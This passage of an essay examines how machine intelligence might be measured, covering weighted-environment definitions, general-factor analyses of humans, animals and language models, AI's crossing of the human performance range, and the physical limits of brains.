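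The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, question the principle behind the weights. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Simple things exist alongside the complex things they make up, as particles do with galaxies and people with nations. Machine learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple models, but those reasons concern ease of computation and performance on new data, and don't require the truth to be simple. Dominitz and Manski also call "simplicity" a vague word that people understand in very different ways.

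Kolmogorov complexity resolves the complaint about vagueness once someone has chosen a machine, but people could disagree about which machine to choose. The complaint about foundations also has a partial answer. Any machine has only finitely many programs below a given length, so weights that add up to 1 must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. Every weighting must therefore favour simple environments over complex ones in the long run. However, this doesn't determine which of two particular environments gets more weight. A weighting could still give half the total to one environment that takes a billion digits to describe.

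### Looking for the right weights

One response is to look for a reference machine that is natural in some objective sense. Markus Müller tried this in 2010. Roughly, he imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with moves more likely between machines that need only a short translator. If the process settled down, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the process never settles down.

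Another idea is to allow only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine. This excludes some rigged machines, but it may not exclude the one on which doing nothing scores highest. By Leike and Hutter's figures, when the ordinary lottery has about 1% of the weight, that machine needs a translator of only seven binary digits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the chosen policy, which takes very little for "do nothing". Someone also has to choose the standard machine, so the rule doesn't remove the problem of choosing a machine.

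A more promising response is to weight the environments that occur in the actual world instead of all computable ones. The trap would then lose nearly all its weight, because nothing in nature is known to cut off all reward forever the first time someone acts.

But the actual world doesn't settle how much weight each environment should get. If we weight environments by volume, almost empty space gets nearly all the weight. If we weight them by how many living things face them, the measure largely reflects how well an agent does in the environments of bacteria. If we weight them by how much time people spend in them, the measure favours humans from the start. Alexander adds the example of a chess champion trapped on the sinking *Titanic*. The champion will almost certainly never play again, yet most people would still count the ability to play as part of the champion's intelligence. A weighting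 based on what actually happens would therefore have to include some things that could have happened, and someone has to decide which. Restricting the weights to the actual world makes absurd rankings much less likely, but it doesn't pick out one correct ranking.

Alexander proposes comparing agents by an election instead of by numbers. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that elections with finitely many voters can't meet two modest conditions unless one voter dictates the result. The result must follow any unanimous preference, and the choice between two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two. A dictator would be bad here because it would reduce intelligence to success in one environment, where any agent's reward can be matched by another agent that blindly repeats the same moves.

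With infinitely many voters, the two conditions can hold without a dictator. But there are many ways to count the votes, and they can rank the same two agents differently. Mathematicians have proved only that such methods exist, and nobody can write down a complete example. Alexander sees the variety as an advantage, because different electorates might measure different kinds of intelligence. This is a reasonable way to think about intelligence, but it means giving up a single scale.

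### Measuring learning or generality instead

Chollet's measure scores how efficiently a system learns. For each task, it multiplies the skill the system reaches by how far the task differs from the system's training, then divides by the system's built-in knowledge plus its relevant experience. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 at a card game that differs from their training by 0.6, and both start with built-in knowledge worth 0.1. If one needs experience worth 0.2 and the other needs 0.5, the first scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

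Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in the definition, arguing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But this objection concerns brain size, not the amount of experience, and their own measure already favours fast learners, since slow ones miss rewards while they learn.

Chollet also defines difficulty, knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly and they depend on the choice of reference machine. But this dependence is usually much weaker than in Legg and Hutter's sum. If changing the machine adds a hundred digits to a program, a weight in their sum could change by a factor of 10³⁰, while the length of a million-digit solution changes by only one part in ten thousand.

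Chollet's measure still has the problem of weights, because its last step averages over tasks, and someone has to assign each task a value. Chollet says these values are subjective, and gives high value to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest. Intelligence is then always relative to a chosen range of tasks, and we can fairly compare only systems that can learn the same tasks to the same level. The measure can't rank Deep Blue against a chimpanzee, and Chollet doesn't think any absolute scale could.

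Dhar and colleagues want to measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a system's average success on tasks drawn from some distribution, *Q*. Their example is a robot that has to play handball, badminton and polo. An average is easy to estimate, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

However, *Q* is a set of weights. If the tasks are all computable environments and *Q* gives each one a probability proportional to 2 to the power −*K*, a system's generality equals its universal intelligence, apart from a constant factor. Dhar and colleagues say that testers need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, not an agreed, fixed list, but whether a sample is representative depends on *Q*. For example, a robot that rides badly would score much higher if polo made up a thousandth of *Q* than if it made up a third.

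Dhar and colleagues show that testing on more tasks makes the estimate of the average over *Q* more precise. The error falls roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred tasks give about a tenth of the error of one. But this precision gives no reason to choose *Q*. The proposal also plots success against difficulty, which doesn't avoid the choice either, because someone still has to average over all the tasks at each level, and a hard sum and a hard polo shot may be equally difficult for quite different systems.

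The choice of weights matters much less if systems that do well on one kind of task usually do well on the others too.

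## Whether abilities rise and fall together in people, animals and machines

To measure how far people who do well on one test also do well on another, psychologists use a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose five people take three tests, each marked out of five:

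| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| David | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Eva | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The average on every test is 3. To correlate vocabulary with arithmetic, we multiply each person's distances from the average on the two tests, then add the products. Anna's distances are 2 and 1, so her product is 2. Ben's and Carla's products are 0, David's is 1 and Eva's is 4, for a total of 7. If the two columns were identical, the total would be 10, so the correlation is 7/10, or 0.7. The other two pairs of tests also correlate at 0.7. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair in a set of tests correlates positively.

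Factor analysis is used to find a few dimensions that could account for such correlations. The related method of principal component analysis finds the weighted total of scores that captures the most variation between people. In the table, the best weights are equal, and this first component captures (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 80% of the variation. With three unrelated tests, it would capture only a third. In a large set of ability tests, the dominant dimension is called the general factor, or *g*.

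Even a component that accounts for 80% of the variation in scores can't show whether Anna, Ben or Carla is the most able, because their totals are equal and they differ only in their strengths. A general factor describes how the members of one group differ from one another. It doesn't measure how good the group is as a whole, because adding ten points to every score would leave the correlations unchanged.

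### Why human abilities go together

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the positive manifold in 1904. Later researchers found it with very different tests and in many populations, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and the first component usually captures 40 to 60% of the variation. People's *g* scores also help to predict their education, work performance and health. The pattern is well established, but psychologists disagree about its cause.

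Spearman thought that every test draws on a single "mental energy", much like the engine power in Boring's comparison. Arthur Jensen later suggested that the common cause was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and other researchers have proposed a particular brain network. In all these accounts, *g* is a real capacity that some people have more of than others.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any such capacity. Suppose the mind consists of a hundred small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on fifty of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, and correlate at about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests explains 55% of the variance, well within the human range, even though this mind has no general ability. Process overlap theory, a modern version of the idea, also attributes the correlations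 to mental processes that different tests share.

A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what her teacher says about arithmetic, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. If two abilities start out unrelated, and each ends up as its own starting level plus half of the other's, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

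Sets of tests built independently by different researchers give *g* scores that correlate above 0.95, which defenders of a single capacity can cite as evidence that the tests all measure the same thing. But Thomson's theory also predicts high correlations, because ten tests together use nearly all of the hundred skills. The totals on two separate sets of ten would correlate at about 0.91, and larger sets would correlate more strongly. Experiments could separate the theories better than correlations can. Teaching a child more words should eventually help her arithmetic if abilities strengthen one another, but not if vocabulary and arithmetic both only reflect the speed of her neurons.

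The dispute matters more for other minds than for people. Another mind might have much more *g* if *g* is one capacity, such as neural speed, but if *g* comes from the way human skills overlap, there may be no single thing to have more of. Critics such as Howard Gardner, who proposed several separate intelligences, object that a single factor hides abilities worth knowing about. Most modern theories arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

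### Mice, primates and comparisons between species

Something like *g* also appears in animals. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks that required different senses and movements, such as finding their way around and telling smells apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation. However, the better learners were also keener explorers, so part of the factor may reflect temperament rather than intelligence. In 2017, Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they wanted more checks that the factor measures intelligence, particularly in primates.

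Researchers can compare species in a similar way, with each species taking the place of one person. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and learning from others in 62 primate species, and adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species. Species with many reports of one kind of behaviour tended to have many of the others. This is some evidence that primates fit a rough common scale. But primates are close relatives with similar hands and eyes, so the same scale may not fit other animals. Tool use, for example, is an unfair test for a dolphin, which has no hands.

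A factor found within one species can't be used to rank different species. Suppose two mice score 8 and 9 at tracking smells and 1 and 2 at puzzles, while two people score 1 and 2 at smells and 8 and 9 at puzzles. In each species the better tracker is also the better puzzler, so the correlation is perfect. Across all four, the correlation is −0.96. Studying only the mice or only the people would not reveal this negative correlation.

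The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who design tests for AI, points out that an ability shared by nearly every member of a population explains none of the differences between them, so factor analysis won't find it. Among people, nearly everyone can hold a conversation, so this ability contributes very little to *g*, although it is one of the largest differences between humans and mice. The dimension that best separates people from one another may therefore leave out much of what separates people from other animals.

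### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have also applied these methods to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of questions) as a test. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models. In a 2024 study, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates and other redundant ones, leaving 591, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac thought the scores showed achievement rather than intelligence, because the scores reflected acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems.

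Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and again found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, March 2026). All ten benchmarks correlated strongly with it. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. One of their own tests, a set of picture puzzles, had almost no correlation with the average benchmark score (0.09). But they ran it on only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

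Krakauer's study, from April 2026, asked whether the factor has changed over time. It used four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and grouped the models by release date:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
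| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in the second period every company used the same method, training larger models on more text. After that they began to specialise, and the last period brought reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. These did especially well on hard mathematics and science, but less well on tests of recall.

The 64% figure is very weak evidence, because the last period has only four models. Krakauer accepts that four are too few to confirm a second factor. To see what chance alone produces, he shuffled each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real relation between the tests. With seven models and four tests, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty, and with four models it would do so more often. That figure is therefore compatible with a general factor that has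 weakened, one that hasn't, or none at all.

The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, and Krakauer attributes it to real differences in how companies built them. But average scores were also rising, and correlations usually shrink when everyone tested is close to the top. In the table of five people, every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, but the correlation drops to −0.5 for every pair when only Anna, Ben and Carla are included. A narrower spread of ability could have caused at least part of the fall.

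Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, because a model that scores above its own general level on one test must score below it on another. With five tests that count about equally, the average has to be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive, between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

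### Why the models' scores move together

A high correlation between benchmarks doesn't show that one ability lies behind them. The most obvious other explanation is that newer language models are better at almost everything. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

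Krakauer checked for this by removing the steady improvement over time from each benchmark. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time inflated the general factor but didn't create all of it. Size has a similar effect, because larger models tend to do better on all tasks. Across 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after allowing for the models' size.

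Other causes are harder to remove. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they pick up many of the same facts and skills. Developers work to improve their models' scores on popular benchmarks. They may also withhold weak models, which would make the released ones an unrepresentative sample. These causes have no close parallel among the schoolchildren Spearman tested.

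Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all.

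Epoch AI's own data slightly favour the contingent world, in which models do well across benchmarks because developers train them separately for each skill. The first component captured about half the variation across a varied set of benchmarks. A weaker second component, barely distinguishable from noise, set apart Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern matched Anthropic's priorities at the time, and a company's priorities should affect its models' relative strengths less if one ability determined all the scores. But the two worlds are extremes, and a model could owe part of its success to skills that carry over between tasks and part to separate training.

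The number of factors also depends on how researchers treat the scores. Kearns found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in the raw scores. He then rescaled the scores so that a gain near the top or bottom of a test counted for more than the same gain in the middle. The same models and tasks now produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 37%. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, so a single dominant factor is partly a result of the method.

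### Profiles instead of a single score

Language models are "jagged", in that they solve some hard problems and fail some easy ones, but one to three factors could still describe the differences between them. If every model is good at recalling facts and bad at reading clocks, all of them are jagged in the same way, and one factor could describe nearly all the differences between them. The ADeLe Team thinks jaggedness rules out so few factors, which is partly why it prefers an ability profile, where several abilities are reported separately. The example does give a good reason to want a profile, because the single factor wouldn't reveal that every model is bad at reading clocks.

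*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's method, which rates what a question demands on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds; five cover fields of knowledge; and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Written guidelines define the levels on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. GPT-4o, a language model, used these guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

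To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot the model's success at each level of demand for that knowledge. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this was 4.3. Adding a thousand very hard questions would lower the model's average mark but should barely change this figure. Unlike a factor score, the figure also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

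A profile can also explain why a model fails. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, however high its third is. Across 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training to reason at length improved logic and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other minds. The ratings also help to predict success on unfamiliar kinds of task. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a statistical model based on the ratings identified which was which about 85% of the time.

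People still decided to use 18 scales and wrote the guidelines for every level, and a 4 in logic isn't equivalent to a 4 in social understanding. The team hopes that such abilities will apply to humans, animals and machines alike, but the scales cover only tasks set in text, which can't be given to animals such as mice.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a profile based more directly on human psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take unpublished tests of each faculty. The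 profile would show what percentage of those adults the system beats on each one. The paper includes only hypothetical profiles.

Percentages like these are easy to understand, but they don't show how far a system exceeds humans. A system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample and one that beats them by a vast margin both score 100%. A list drawn from human psychology also leaves out abilities that humans lack. Burnell and colleagues expect to find some of these in machines and call their list a starting point. Someone also has to weight the tests within each faculty.

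### How far a general factor supports a ranking

A general factor takes the weight of each test from the data rather than from one person's opinion. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, recommends methods of this kind for public rankings of language models. A plain average treats all tests as interchangeable, whereas these methods give more weight to tests that separate the models well. How well a test separates them depends on which models take it, so the weights still describe a particular group.

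Within such a group, a general factor makes it much more likely that one member outscores another on every test. Suppose that every two abilities correlate at 0.5, which is typical of human tests with a strong general factor, and that scores follow a bell curve. The chance that one of two randomly chosen people outscores the other on all *n* tests is then 2/(*n* + 1). This is 18% for ten tests and almost 10% for twenty. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance would be one in 512 for ten tests and about one in half a million for twenty.

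So even with a strong general factor, in about four pairs out of five neither one scores higher on all ten tests. Their order depends on how the tests are weighted, though often only slightly, since totals on two different sets of ten tests would agree closely. That agreement is enough for a useful rough scale of people, and probably of recent language models, but not for an exact one.

Extending the scale to all possible minds is much harder because there is no natural population of them to test, so every result depends on which minds are in the sample. If the sample of 156 language models also included ten thousand specialised programs, each excellent at one of the ten benchmarks and useless at the other nine, the correlations would almost vanish.

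## How wide the human range is and how much lies above it

Nobody can draw a fair sample of all possible minds, but people and machines have often taken the same tests. The results bear on two questions: how far apart the weakest and strongest humans are, and how much room there is above the strongest. Yudkowsky addresses both in one diagram, which places Einstein beside the village idiot. The answers are independent, since humans could vary enormously and still fall far short of what is possible, or they could all be close together just below the limit.

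### How far apart people are

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on how AI is likely to develop, argues that the human range is large compared with whatever lies below it. On most tasks human performance goes down to zero, since a person in a coma fails at everything, and there seem to be people at every level between zero and the best. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people were all good enough to work or compete in their field, so the whole population probably varies more.

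Large differences in output don't necessarily reflect large differences in ability. If a discovery takes six steps, and one scientist is 50% better than another at each, she will produce about eleven times as much. AI Impacts also warns that learning and non-cognitive skills may account for some of the gap.

Chess has a clearer unit, the Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1,500 and a professional at 2,200. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest human rating on record. The average player is therefore 700 points above a beginner and almost 1,400 below Carlsen, so human ability at chess varies widely.

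Yudkowsky placed the least and most intelligent people close together on the scale of intelligence mainly because human brains are so alike. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that machines can look alike and still perform very differently. In Grace's example, a yard is full of rocket cars that look the same, but some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, and an afternoon's work could make it fast because nearly all the necessary design work is already in it. An inventor whose first home-made car is just as slow might be two centuries away from building a fast one. In the same way, the cleverest people may have better-built copies of the ordinary human brain rather than a better design. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would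 differ in intelligence however hard it was to improve the design.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers that, because human brains are similar, AI will go from the level of the slowest human to that of the cleverest almost at once. A reader asked Grace whether computers might also quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace thought it would be strange for AI researchers to have a good design but only broken examples of it. Language models have since made the reader's suggestion seem more plausible, because developers made much of their progress by training broadly the same design on more data with more computing power.

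### What crossing times measure

We can also study the human range by measuring how long machines take to cross it. The first complete chess program, from 1957, already played at about beginner level. AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a higher rating than any human, rather than to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, because one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and overtook the best players in 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years for that game. In image recognition, programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

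Two recent tests suggest that AI systems are now crossing the human range even faster. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts a system into small interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The designers gave each environment to ten people and kept it only if at least two solved it completely at first sight. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but it needed a special test setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

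The other test is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
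| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Above the best human, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Above beginner by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | No comparable figure | 100%, November 2026 | |

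The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the speed of progress as well as the distance, and progress is much faster now, so the crossing times don't show that the range is about forty times wider in chess than in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, estimates that the computing power a given sum buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over the 49 years of the chess crossing, that multiplies it by about 400 million. Today investment is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and better algorithms make each computation go about three times further each year. Together these make "effective" computing power grow roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate a 400-millionfold increase takes less than nine years. This is only an illustration, because chess programs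 also owed a lot to better software, but it shows how faster progress can make a range seem to shrink even though humans haven't changed.

The timings also start at different points in the human range. Chess programs started at the bottom, whereas people who design tests for modern AI look for tasks that the best current models still fail. A typical adult would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the fourteen months cover only the very top of the human range and perhaps some of the space above it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that for some other tasks, researchers tested the programs only against experts, so nobody can date the start.

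Percentages can exaggerate a change too. If every problem on a test is about equally hard, a small gain in ability can raise a model's score from almost 0% to almost 100%. Elo points avoid this problem because they measure how often one player beats another.

The two ARC-AGI-3 setups show that a score also depends on the software around a model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% on a setup that preserved its reasoning between steps. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A month earlier, The Decoder had reported that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup, where it lost its reasoning after every action. A person who forgot their reasoning after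 every move would probably do badly too. The adapted setup is arguably the fairer way to compare models with humans, though the standard one is fairer for comparing models with each other.

Crossing times are useful for measuring how long machines stay within the human range on a task, given the actual level of effort. That period used to last decades but can now last only months. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times are a poor guide if future progress happens differently, for example through machines that improve themselves.

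### Whether AI has already reached human level

The chess and Go programs crossed the human range in one skill. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that language models had reached human level in general intelligence. By this they mean broad competence across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They don't require a human-like way of thinking, or perfection and mastery of every task, which no person has. Johnson, a writer at the University of California, San Diego, where all four authors work, explains that they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, and researchers at the same university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads. The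 third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have passed the first two, and that we accept other people as intelligent on much weaker evidence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that high test scores are not general intelligence, which originally meant flexible and reliable performance in new situations. Models can score well because developers trained them on material that resembles the tests, and they can reach the same answers as people in a different way. When people and models judged the reliability of news sources, they often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less sure while the models stayed confident. This is a weakness, because using an answer well includes knowing when to doubt it.

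Another argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is now much less convincing. They thought that AI's mathematical successes came mostly from recombining known techniques on isolated problems, some of which were open mainly because few people had tried them. The Riemann hypothesis does not fit that description. ARC-AGI-3, which models had barely begun to solve when the reply appeared, tests the kind of adaptation to new situations that they wanted to see, though only in small artificial worlds.

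A complete account of a mechanism doesn't rule out intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in a letter to *Nature* titled *AI and the human mind*, objects that we know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict text, and that this mechanism explains what they do without reference to intelligence. But if neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, people would still be able to plan a journey or learn a language.

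In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that good replies aren't enough for intelligence, because an enormous table could list a good reply to every possible message and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table would be impossibly large. With thirty characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible messages of a hundred characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, because the example only has to show that intelligence and good replies are different things. It does show that, if intelligence includes how a system produces its answers. However, a language model is far too small to store a reply to every message, so it must do more than look up replies. Maudlin replies that language models show an unintelligent system can be fairly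 small, but this assumes they are unintelligent.

Daniel Story, in the same discussion, noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but when critics point out that language models have no bodies, they answer that a disembodied alien could still be intelligent. This may be true, but the alien couldn't do the human tasks that involve controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. Chen and colleagues also say that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. That is reasonable if intelligence means the ability to do things, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

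Genewein and colleagues set a similar standard, roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and think AI hasn't met it. They agree that current models far exceed people in many respects, but find them too uneven, with weaknesses in continual learning and reliable planning. The two sides disagree less about what models can do than about how many weak points a generally intelligent system may have. People range from someone who can't add up a bank deposit slip to Carlsen, so "human level" is too broad a target for anyone to say exactly when a machine reached it.

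### How close brains are to physical limits

Evolution may have little room left to improve a brain made of neurons. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes several difficulties. Larger brains have longer connections, so signals take more than a hundred times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. Communication already takes four fifths of the energy that the human cortex uses.

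Shrinking neurons would bring them closer together, but thin axons are noisy. Axons send signals by opening tiny channels in their membranes, and heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon, but it can set off a false signal in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The thinnest axons in the brain probably send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin concludes that parts of the cortex are already close to the limit.

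Primates have got around some of these problems. Their neurons stay small even in species with larger brains, so humans fit 86 billion of them into a 1.4-kilogram brain. A rodent with that many would need a 45-kilogram brain. Evolution might find other solutions, but honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have circuits with a similar basic arrangement for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that this design is hard to improve on using neurons.

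These are limits on neurons, and physics allows much more. The fastest axons carry signals at around 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million. A signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and in that time light in a fibre travels 300 kilometres. A machine the size of a small country could therefore pass signals across itself as quickly as a brain does.

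Physics also allows machines to be much more energy-efficient than brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If it handles up to 10¹⁶ signals a second, as Yudkowsky estimates, each signal uses at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one binary digit can take, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, or about 700,000 times less. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap machines could close in practice, because a signal in the brain does more than erase a digit and nobody knows how to build a useful computer that works near the limit.

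*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates how fast a mind could think on existing chips. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one neural signal took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, completing a year of thought in about 53 minutes. The thousand is a guess, though the supplement argues that it is generous. Fast switches alone are also not enough, because large AI systems can spend much of their time moving data between memory and processors, as Genewein and colleagues point out. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of what is physically possible, not as a forecast.

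### Faster, more numerous and better minds

If a mind thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, it has the same thoughts sooner. Running many copies of a mind gets more done at once, and improving its methods reduces the work each task takes. All three could put machines above humans, but by different amounts and at different tasks.

Adding every whole number from 1 to a billion shows how much methods matter. A person who adds one number a second needs almost 32 years, and a mind 10,000 times faster needs about 28 hours. Someone who notices that the numbers form half a billion pairs, each with a total of 1,000,000,001, needs about a minute. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that in AI, giving a crude search more computing power fails in almost every realistic task, including chess, and that the large gains come from searching more cleverly.

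Copies are useful when many people could share the work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working nonstop. But copies don't help with steps that have to happen in order, so if such steps make up a tenth of a project, even an unlimited number of copies can make it only ten times faster. Identical copies may also all make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more a group of similar models can achieve together than its members could separately.

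Copies of an AI system can share their experience directly instead of explaining it in words. Partly for this reason, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of systems count. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Billions of fast human-level systems might meet that standard.

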